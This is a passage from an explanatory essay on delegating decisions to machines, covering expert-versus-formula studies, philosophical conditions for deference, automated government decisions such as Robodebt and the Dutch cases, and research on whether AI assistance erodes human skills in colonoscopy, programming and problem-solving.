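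The formulas succeed partly because they apply the same rule to every case. Researchers have tested this by fitting a simple formula to an expert's own past judgments and seeing whether it predicts better than the expert. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* gathers many such comparisons. In one, nine nuclear medicine physicians estimated from 280 patient profiles how likely each patient was to have serious coronary artery disease, and the researchers compared the estimates with images of the arteries. In the medical studies, the differences between formulas and experts were mostly small, with some favoring the formulas and others the experts. Still, using this kind of formula is an unusually mild form of delegation, because it applies the physician's own priorities in the same way every time.

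People can also do much of the work. Unstructured judgment does worse than formulas at predicting whether young sexual offenders will reoffend. But according to *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*, ratings on a structured checklist predict about as well as formulas when researchers add them up mechanically. The forms for abdominal pain worked similarly, by making doctors look for the same findings every time.

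None of these studies shows which goals a decision should serve. Somebody has to choose an outcome before researchers can count correct predictions. For example, *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* reports that doctors' intuitive estimates of how long patients with incurable cancer will live are mostly inaccurate and too optimistic. A formula may give a patient a better estimate, but she still has to decide whether two more months are worth the side effects of another round of treatment. Similarly, a parole formula may predict who will break the rules, but people still have to decide how much risk society should accept to let a prisoner go home.

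This may explain some of the resistance to formulas. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* attributes it partly to practitioners who don't think their decisions need improving, and to misunderstandings that make the methods seem dehumanising. Those are fair criticisms of an expert who insists on guessing survival times. But a parole officer can understand a formula and still object that it counts only broken rules and ignores what prison does to a family.

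### Choosing a career

Suppose a school leaver is choosing between nursing and music. A program trained on data from thousands of earlier school leavers predicts that she would earn more as a nurse and stay in the job longer. Moor gave career choice as an example of a decision with fuzzy standards, because for many people no later result shows whether they chose correctly.

Some of the reasons that Raz's first condition refers to already apply to the school leaver, such as her need for an income and her dislike of night shifts. Others depend on what she will come to care about, which she will partly settle by choosing a career and living with it. The program can't follow those reasons better than she can, because they don't exist yet. Placani raises two problems for Raz that are especially serious here. The school leaver may be unable to tell whether the program's advice helps her follow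 reason better, because what reason requires is vague. She may also have no common scale for comparing a better choice with one she makes herself.

Even a program that could predict her satisfaction perfectly would probably fail the second condition, because deciding what to do with one's life is a large part of what agency is for. Kuflik made a similar point with smaller examples. He imagined a program that knows a man's family so well that he can type a few words and have it order the ideal birthday present for his mother. She would get something she likes, but he wouldn't have thought about her, which is much of the point of a present. Similarly, people gain nothing by having a computer finish their crossword.

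It would still be a mistake to keep machines out of career decisions entirely, because whether it is reasonable to use one depends on which part of the decision it takes over. If the school leaver chooses nursing and doesn't care which of two similar hospitals she works in, she loses nothing by letting a program pick. She could also use its forecasts of musicians' incomes to make a better-informed choice of career.

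### Less harm and fewer moral agents

Raz's second condition doesn't specify how much it is worth to decide for oneself when other people's lives are at stake. Berber (2023) argues in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* that societies may have to choose between a world with less harm and one in which people remain moral agents.

The argument begins with the responsibility gap that Matthias described. A doctor can say that she followed a system that was better than her, and its engineers can say that they reduced the number of errors. With so many people involved, everyone can keep a moral distance from a bad result. Berber expects people to find this attractive, because hard moral decisions are stressful and mistakes bring guilt. The philosopher John Danaher had already argued that people who only approve a machine's decisions are "rubber-stamping" and exercise very little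 agency. They would eventually become moral patients, people whom others could still help or harm but who would do little themselves.

If the machines did cause less harm, however, people who kept these decisions for themselves would be letting others suffer harm that could have been avoided. Berber compares this with the old theological problem of why a perfectly good and powerful God would allow evil. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga developed one answer, which is that free will is valuable enough to justify allowing the evil people do with it. Anyone who accepts that answer has a reason to reject a world in which nearly faultless machines make the decisions.

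The comparison leaves out the people affected by the decision. When a doctor insists on choosing every dose herself, she exercises her moral agency, but ten more patients get the wrong dose. Her moral development would be a strange justification for that harm. A doctor also exercises moral agency when she studies a program's record, decides to defer to it and keeps watching the results. Berber's worry is more convincing when it concerns a whole society in which hardly anyone makes serious moral decisions any more, because that loss wouldn't be visible in any single case.

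Berber doesn't resolve the dilemma, but points out that people made a similar trade when they gave up the right to settle their own disputes and let courts do it, which most regard as progress. Berber suggests deciding separately for each use. A society might accept automated decisions that save hundreds of lives but refuse those that only increase profits.

Alternatively, the machine could give its reasons and leave the final decision to a person. Berber sees the appeal, but notes that this takes time, and delays in medicine can be fatal. Also, if the system makes fewer errors than the person does, she may accept advice she believes is wrong, because she would be blamed more for her own mistake than for following the machine's. This resembles Woods's double bind, and it would get worse as the machine became more accurate.

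### Decisions that people could not endorse

The doctor chose to rely on the program, but people usually don't choose to have a machine make decisions about them. Raz's first condition is met when a person follows her own reasons better by obeying. A scoring program may help the loan officer follow the bank's reasons, but it doesn't help the baker follow his own, so the bank needs some other way to justify the decision to him.

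Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) that it is wrong to subject people to a decision system unless principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse would allow it. A reasonable person accepts fair terms of cooperation if others do too, so this condition doesn't give everyone a veto. For example, a teacher who teaches badly can't reasonably object to every system that would reveal it.

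Rubel and colleagues' main example is IMPACT, which public schools in Washington, DC used to score teachers and decide whom to fire. Much of a teacher's score could come from a value-added model, a formula that estimates from yearly test results how much the teacher contributed to students' progress. They cite the American Statistical Association, which found that teachers account for about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in test scores. The formula therefore had to detect a small effect among much larger ones, such as poverty. In the city's poorest ward, 88 percent of students came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the richest.

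Besides being unreliable, the scores also depended on conditions such as hunger, which teachers can't be responsible for, and broken air conditioning, which they shouldn't have to repair to keep their jobs. The system may also have been hardest on teachers in poor districts, many of whom belonged to minorities. Rubel and colleagues think that teachers could have endorsed the same flawed scores as private feedback, but not for a decision with stakes as high as dismissal.

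Two teachers in Tennessee, Teresa Wagner and Jennifer Braeuner, had an even clearer complaint. The state did not test the subjects they taught, so its scoring system rated them on their whole school's results. Both had excellent marks from classroom observers, but the school's score pulled their totals down to middling. As a result, Wagner lost a bonus and Braeuner lost the chance to be considered for tenure.

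Defenders of such systems can reply that a flawed formula may be fairer than a head teacher with favourites. Rubel and colleagues grant that reducing favouritism could improve education. If every alternative is worse, a teacher can't reasonably reject a system just because it makes mistakes. That argument might justify parts of IMPACT, but it doesn't justify what Tennessee did when it let a score for other people's work outweigh the better evidence it had about Wagner and Braeuner.

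The two women would have the same complaint if a clerk had calculated the score by hand. The endorsement test requires anyone who applies a rule to other people, by whatever means, to be able to justify it to them, so it doesn't rule out machines as such.

### Where the two sides agree

Defenders of delegation and its critics could both accept that it is reasonable to let a machine make a decision if:

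- people have settled what the decision is for, and can check later whether it served that purpose;
- the machine has passed Moor's test of competence on cases like those it will face;
- making the choice is not itself a large part of what matters to the person whose choice it is;
- the people it decides about could reasonably endorse the way it judges them, given what they stand to lose;
- somebody with enough time and knowledge reviews the results and can end the arrangement, with a workable alternative ready.

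A good dosing program can meet all five conditions. The career program fails the first and third, and IMPACT failed at least the fourth.

The two sides would still disagree about how freely people should be able to override a machine that meets the conditions. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by counting, as in the case of the doctor's 100 patients. But *Betting Against the Odds* reports that even in prisons and probation, where professionals may override an offender's risk score, few researchers have studied how professionals use that power.

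Moor and Weizenbaum would also disagree about a machine that sentenced criminals more fairly than any judge, by standards everyone accepted. Moor would consider using it, but Weizenbaum would refuse on principle. A better study of the machine's accuracy wouldn't bring them closer, because they could accept the same figures and still disagree.

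## What happened when governments automated decisions about citizens?

A student, driver or unemployed person who disagrees with a government's decision can't go to another government, the way a baker refused by one bank can try another. The technicians and pilots in the earlier studies could at least see the program they worked with, but people who apply for benefits usually see only the decision letter.

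### From the caseworker to the designer

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that "street-level bureaucrats", the minor officials who deal directly with the public, in effect make policy because they decide how the rules apply to each case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced what happened to such officials in two Dutch agencies once computers arrived.

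The first agency awarded student grants. Its officials had enormous leeway. They knew many of their students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on. If a shopkeeper kept poor accounts, the officials estimated his income. They gave one girl less than a boy would have received because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

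The agency that assessed students' applications began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But a computer can print standard letters only if officials sort their cases into standard categories, and once those categories are fixed, the agency also knows which facts to collect. Each automated step therefore forced the agency to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law then spelled out the whole assessment, and the agency replaced its officials with typists who entered data from forms. From then on, a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. When students began entering their own data, the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

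The second case is speeding fines. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge had the last word. That year the government moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and set up a central collection agency. A camera now photographed the number plate, and computers sent out a fixed fine. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing used to have a chance of paying less, but the new law didn't allow such reductions. At first the agency didn't print its telephone number on the notices.

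Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in both agencies moved to the people who design the system, who now decide once, for everybody, what the vague words in a law mean. The designers of the student finance system, for example, turned the rules on travel expenses into a formula, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of the law. Bovens and Zouridis regard such choices as a form of legislation and think parliament should be able to check them.

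A designer's mistake in a formula affects every applicant, not only the people on one official's list. It is also easier to correct, because one court ruling can change the formula for the whole country, whereas no court could have corrected every official's opinion of girls who sew.

Two agencies are a small sample, and Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to offices that process thousands of similar cases under if-then laws. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. In both of their cases, though, the law changed along with the computers. In *iDecide* (2019), Melissa Perry, an Australian federal judge, warned that governments may replace discretion with strict criteria because strict criteria are easier to automate. The driver with the missing sign lost his argument this way. Parliament had already made his excuse irrelevant before the computer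 processed his case without taking it into account.

### Thirty welfare decisions

Bovens and Zouridis believed that full automation had made the execution of the law almost perfect. As evidence, they cited *Expert system support and juridical quality* (2000), in which Groothuis and Svensson checked decisions that a Dutch municipality had made with an expert system for social assistance. Groothuis described this study again, along with a second one on housing assistance, in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (2006).

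About a fifth of Dutch municipalities used the social assistance software. An official answered a series of questions about the applicant, and the software displayed a provisional conclusion after each answer, then drafted a report and the decision letter. The official could change the drafts or print them as they were. In 1999 the municipality in the study made 1,145 decisions on first applications. The researchers picked 30 at random and checked each file against a list of everything the law required.

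They found 25 errors, and the manager of the department agreed that they were errors. Groothuis sorted them by how much help the program gave with the task in which the error occurred:

| Help from the program | Errors in 30 social assistance decisions | Errors in 200 housing assistance decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 19 |
| Incomplete | 16 | 2 |
| None | 8 | 0 |
| All errors | 25 | 21 |
| Errors in the content of the decision | 8 | 0 |

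Sixteen of the social assistance errors, a majority, arose where the program did only part of the job. In 11 of them, the program's draft letter didn't justify the decision properly, for instance because it left out steps of the calculation, and the officials didn't fix the text, though they could have. The other five concerned sanctions. The law required officials to consider certain circumstances before imposing a sanction. The program drafted the sanction but gave no help with the circumstances, and the officials skipped them. In a pattern related to automation bias, the officials treated the program's incomplete work as complete, although nothing it had displayed was false.

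The study shows that many errors got past officials who had both the duty and the means to correct them. Officials may have caught others, but the researchers checked final decisions, so a draft that an official had corrected would have looked like any other correct decision. The figures in the table aren't error rates, because nobody counted how many tasks fell into each category, and one file could contain several errors. The study also didn't include a comparison with officials working without the program.

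The national ministry's housing program handled three quarters of its forms without human involvement, and nobody read its letters before they went out. Groothuis checked 200 of the 1,031,000 decisions the ministry made on first applications in a year and found no errors in their content. That is an impressive result for a complicated calculation, but the true error rate could still have been as high as about 1.5 percent, or about 15,000 decisions.

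In 16 of the 200 cases, the letter gave inadequate reasons because the standard text left out part of the reasoning. Those people apparently received the right amount, but they had no good way of knowing it. Someone who can't follow a decision can't judge whether to object, so a poorly explained decision can reduce a person's agency even when it is correct.

Bovens and Zouridis suggested that a half-automated office may be worse than either the old kind or a fully automatic one. The two Dutch programs fit that idea, but only social assistance required officials to weigh people's circumstances; the housing rules left no room for judgment. A fully automatic program for social assistance might have left out that weighing.

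### Australia's rules for expert systems

In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government on administrative law, published a report called *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*. Australian agencies already used expert systems widely. *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (McMillan, 2007) reproduces the council's list of these systems, which includes programs for setting tax and welfare rates, ranking military officers for promotion, and deciding whether to inspect imported goods. John McMillan was a member of the council and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government.

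The council set out 27 principles based on five values: lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. It said a program should generally make a decision by itself only where the law leaves nothing to judgment. In other cases, a program could help the official but shouldn't steer her towards a particular outcome. CIO Australia's *Government review finds humans better experts than software* summed up the report's position as keeping control and responsibility with people. A 2007 guide that several agencies based on the principles added that staff should be able to check the rules and decisions by hand, that the system should keep a plain-English record of each step, and that every notice should tell people how to challenge the decision.

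The council had good reasons not to reject such programs. One program at the Department of Veterans' Affairs guided officials through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. By the department's own estimate, 30 percent fewer officers decided 30 percent more claims, and decided them more consistently, so each officer handled nearly twice as many. McMillan thought that complexity, more than incompetence, caused most of the problems people complained about.

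The National Welfare Rights Network disagreed with the whole approach, arguing that people's lives vary too much for any decision tree to cover every situation in a discretionary decision. McMillan accepted that systems had to allow some discretion but wanted the balance "tipped towards accountability". He also knew that human checks could fail, since his office dealt with officials who insisted that a letter had never arrived because the computer had no record of it.

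Hogan-Doran notes in *Computer says "no"* that the council expected mistakes where legislation was scattered, intricately structured or vaguely worded, or gave officials discretion. The council's principles were sound, but the checklist in the 2007 guide was only advisory. In 2015, the government began a scheme that broke the most basic of the five values.

### Robodebt

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Centrelink, the agency that pays them, had long compared the earnings people reported with the yearly totals that employers gave the tax office. If the figures didn't match, an officer might ask the employer for payslips. Staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year this way.

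In July 2015, Centrelink started a new scheme, which the public came to call Robodebt. It asked the recipient to explain the mismatch instead. If she didn't answer, or no longer had the payslips, Centrelink divided the tax office's total evenly across the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then worked out what she should have received and sent her a bill for the difference. Staff did this by hand until an online system took over in 2016, and the number of cases rose to as many as 20,000 a week.

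Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a job that lasts thirteen fortnights, then loses it and spends the other thirteen fortnights of the year on benefits. She earned A$2,000 a fortnight while she worked and nothing afterwards, and she reported this correctly. Averaging spreads her pay over the year:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Averaging makes her appear to have left A$1,000 of income unreported in every fortnight she was on benefits. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450, leaving her entitled to only A$50. Over thirteen fortnights, the false debt comes to 13 × 450 = A$5,850. Averaging also understates her income for the months she worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she claimed no benefits then.

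The method works if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also miss a real debt. A man on the same benefit who earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next should lose A$50 every second fortnight, but his average of A$100 would not reduce his benefit. People with casual, seasonal or interrupted work were therefore the most likely to get a wrong result, and they are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

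Robodebt was simple rule-based automation rather than an expert system in the strict sense. It matched two sets of records, averaged income, and applied the benefit formula, using no rules drawn from experienced investigators. An expert system built from their knowledge would probably have begun by asking for the payslips, much as MYCIN prompted doctors for missing laboratory results.

The people who received the letters had few useful choices. Some needed payslips several years old from employers that had since closed. The first letters left out the scheme's helpline number, much as the Dutch collection agency had left its number off traffic fines. Centrelink added a 10 percent fee to many debts, passed some to private collectors and took others out of tax refunds. Many people paid because they assumed the government was right or because they couldn't face arguing. Two mothers later told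 the royal commission about their sons, who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

Deanna Amato had moved house, so she missed the letters and learned of her debt of about A$2,750 when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, Centrelink obtained her actual pay records and found that she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the original debt was unlawful, because averaged income alone couldn't establish that she owed anything.

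Officials had heard this long before. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the 2015 cabinet proposal left out their advice. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled several times against debts calculated by averaging. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn from them.

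In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that ministers and senior officials had ignored or hidden the legal problem.

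In 2024 an inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, then reversed its decision in February 2025. That September the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, after their lawyers argued that new evidence from the royal commission justified more compensation. In *Use of automated decision-making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department consults the public on a general legal framework that the royal commission recommended. The paper also draws on the council's 2004 report.

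### Software, law, staff and proof

Four things went wrong in Robodebt, though people often blame a bad algorithm. It helps to imagine changing each of the four separately.

The software did the arithmetic it was meant to do. If the government had kept it and changed only the policy so that a mismatch led to an inquiry and never by itself to a debt, the system would have sent many annoying letters but no false bills. The software's contribution was scale. Officials could hardly have raised hundreds of thousands of debts by hand, and because they would have worked more slowly, somebody might have stopped the scheme before it reached so many people.

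The legal policy was the main fault, because a debt based only on averaging was unlawful whoever calculated it, including the staff who did the work by hand under the same policy in the first year. Centrelink didn't know people's actual incomes, and the council's rule on discretion wouldn't have prevented the scheme, because calculating a benefit from a known income requires almost no judgment and so looks ideal for a machine. Of the council's five values, only lawfulness would have stopped the scheme, and applying it would have required a lawyer's advice and a minister willing to follow that advice.

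Removing staff took away the people who used to phone employers, and left fewer who could notice that the debts made no sense. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Centrelink, did notice and wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain the problem, but the averaging continued. An official who understands a mistake but can't stop it has lost much the same influence as the bank loan officer.

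The last change Robodebt made was to reverse the burden of proof. The Allens Hub (2023), a research centre at the University of New South Wales, told an inquiry into the scheme that administrative law places this burden on the decision-maker and that designers can build that requirement into a system. Under Robodebt, if a recipient said nothing, Centrelink treated her silence as a reason to use a figure it had no evidence for. This change did the most damage to recipients' agency, since a person who has done everything right may be unable to prove it years later. It also made the scheme cheap, because automating the division would have saved very little work if Centrelink had still been required to find the payslips itself.

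The Dutch childcare benefits affair had the same causes in a different mix. Tax officials demanded that parents repay their entire childcare allowance over small faults in their paperwork. According to Radboud Recharge's *How rigid algorithms will soon trouble the government*, parents who couldn't produce the correct invoices quickly enough had to repay everything almost at once. The tax authority also used a computer model to select applications for checking, and for years it counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But the ruinous demands came from a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Dutch parents who went to court therefore lost, whereas Australian courts stopped the policy there once a case reached them. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Bouwmeester (2023) argues that parliaments and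 judges in such scandals generally did too little to restrain the officials who enforced the rules.

The researcher Marlies van Eck studied automated decisions in the Dutch government and found that staff assumed the system was correct whenever it detected a problem. They also kept sending her to somebody else who they thought was responsible.

### When a fixed rule is fairer

These scandals are not enough to show that officials should get their discretion back. Coglianese and Lai point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human administrators have well-documented errors and biases of their own, which have sometimes led to tragedy. A fair comparison sets an automated system against the office it would replace, where staff get tired and have personal opinions that can affect their decisions.

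Fixed rules can also increase the agency of the people they apply to. The old Dutch grants were closer to a favour than a right, so a student couldn't know in advance what she would get and had reason to keep on good terms with the official. Under a published rule, she can plan her life more easily because she can work out her grant before she enrols and complain if the amount is wrong.

Ordinary automated systems have worked better than the scandals suggest. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that in most cases automation had made government more efficient and more legally certain, though errors could have serious consequences for individuals. Famous failures show how bad a failure can be, but they are a poor guide to how often automation fails, because successful systems get little attention.

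One limit of the argument from equal treatment is that a program can apply a biased rule consistently. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that used a program to sort applicants in the 1980s. The program reproduced the pattern of the staff's earlier decisions, including their discrimination against women and people with an immigrant background. Still, such bias is easier to demonstrate in a program than in a committee, because anyone can rerun the program on the same applications, while committee members may forget why they voted as they did.

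A rule can also apply the same calculation to everyone and still harm one group most. Robodebt averaged annual income across fortnights for both a clerk with a steady salary and a fruit picker who worked for one season, but only the fruit picker got a false debt. Treating both fairly required facts about each person, which the government had tried to avoid collecting.

Bovens and Zouridis wanted to keep the fixed rules and add hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it produces a plainly unjust result. This would protect the student with the car, who may have borrowed it from an uncle, and still give the driver with the missing sign somebody to talk to. But hardship clauses help only people who object, and very few Dutch drivers appealed against their fines. Perhaps nearly all the fines were correct, or perhaps most people with a good excuse decided it was easier to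 pay.

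## Do people lose the ability to decide when machines decide for them?

A hardship clause works only if some official can still judge an unusual case. If a program decides all the other cases, that official sees only objections and may never have assessed an ordinary application. Mowshowitz and Woods both warned that people could lose this ability, but even the large British trial of computer-aided diagnosis never removed the program to test whether doctors could still decide alone. Several research teams have recently run that test with newer systems.

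### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of a factory or power plant as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine do the routine work may perform like a beginner. He also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

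Bainbridge described three losses. An operator may lose a skill he once had. A newcomer may never acquire it, because people learn to control a process largely by controlling it and seeing the results. Some people were already concerned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Finally, an operator with the necessary skill may lose track of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but nobody can do that when they have to respond to an alarm within seconds.

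These losses need different remedies. A short refresher may restore a faded skill, but a newcomer who never learned it needs proper training from somebody who still has it. An operator who has lost track of what the plant is doing needs time to look at it, and neither kind of training helps with that.

Monitoring a machine is also hard. When almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Some managers made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether those decisions are right, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

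In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies too. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present.

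### Students who stopped watching

*Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems* (1989) tested whether people notice more when they take an active part. Idaszak and Hulin had 112 male students work in pairs, monitoring a simulated industrial process while a documentary film played nearby. They told some students to learn how the components affected one another and to prevent alarms. They told the others that the computer would signal any problem, so they didn't need to watch the screen constantly.

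The active students noticed alarms after 3.1 seconds on average, and the passive students after 4.8. The active students also spotted the warnings that came before an alarm faster, in 6.7 seconds against 8.8. The passive students scored 24.6 out of 42 in a quiz about the film, and the active students 11.9, so it is fairly clear that the passive students had paid more attention to the film.

The system then failed, and the students had to find the faulty component. According to the paper's summary, active participation also improved diagnosis, but the results barely support that. Active students who talked to their partners gave the most plausible answers and passive students who talked gave the least plausible, but a pattern this strong would occur by chance about 8 times in 100. When the students drew the system from memory, the active and passive groups did almost equally well.

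No student lost a skill in this two-hour session. The passive students lost track of the situation because the researchers had told them they didn't have to follow it, and different instructions would probably have restored their attention. But unlike the technicians in the earlier troubleshooting study, the students didn't choose their roles, so the active students' quicker reactions can't be explained simply by better operators choosing to be active.

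### Colonoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

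Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648). A fall this large would rarely happen by chance, and it remained when the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex.

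But there are good reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost their skill. They had been practising for almost 28 years on average, so it would be surprising if three months of part-time help had undone that. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. In that case they had the same skill but used it less carefully, which is worse for the patient being examined but easier to reverse.

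The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its national screening program on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients in the main comparison had come. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. AI normally raises detection, so the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' own performance may have dropped by more than the AI could make up. The study is observational and can't separate these two explanations.

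A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and took the AI away completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more:

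| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain. The Polish researchers had measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

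This result is reassuring, but it does not rule out a modest loss. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm, and three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The two studies may also have measured different things, because the Norwegian count left out the smallest growths. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors there may have missed mainly small ones.

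*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a single centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. This is also only a correlation, since doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The Norwegian trial, which the review doesn't discuss, makes a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look even less likely.

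### Learning with the answer next to you

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have tested this in a randomized experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a software library most programmers don't know. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on understanding the library's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors in such code.

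The programmers with AI scored 17 percent lower, a gap that Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works, compares to nearly two letter grades. They were only slightly faster, typically taking about 19.5 minutes compared with 23 for those without AI, according to Engineer's Codex, and that difference could easily be chance. The scores differed most on questions about finding errors. According to PPC Land, the programmers without AI had run into three times as many errors during the tasks, so they had more practice at fixing them.

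Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three, people asked for explanations, asked only about concepts, or had the AI write code and then made sure they understood it. The average scores for these patterns ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, people left most of the thinking to the AI, and the averages ranged from 24 to 39 percent. The groups were small, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

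The programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, failed to learn one library but lost none of what they already knew. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last. Someone who used Trio every day without leaving the work to the AI might close the gap within a week.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one of them, people solved 12 fraction problems, alone or with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI got 57 percent of these right, while those who had worked alone got 74 percent right. The AI group also skipped nearly twice as many.

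Much of that gap may have come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who couldn't do fractions failed this check if they worked alone but passed it if the AI answered for them. The check excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a second experiment in which everyone took a short test before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with 71 percent correct against 77, but was still unlikely to be due to chance.

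Most of the harm occurred among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They got 65 percent right afterwards, while those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 percent, almost the same as the people without AI. Compared with the test at the start, the share of problems the answer-seekers solved fell by 11 percentage points, and the share they skipped rose by 11 points. That looks more like giving up than forgetting how fractions work. Giving up also didn't reduce anyone's pay, which did not depend on getting the answers right. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, produced a similar result, but all three experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI.

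*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes the most encouraging of the new experiments. The researchers gave 124 people puzzles in which they had to put six objects in the right order. During the middle part of the session, two groups could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object, while a third group had no help. People earned one point for each puzzle they solved, but each press lost them a tenth of a point in one group and nearly a fifth in the other.

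When everyone worked alone again, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for those who had paid more for it. All three groups had improved, so cheap help seems to have slowed learning without reversing it, and expensive help did no measurable harm. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. This last finding is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the results for the programmers and the people doing fractions.

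### Which skills can people afford to lose?

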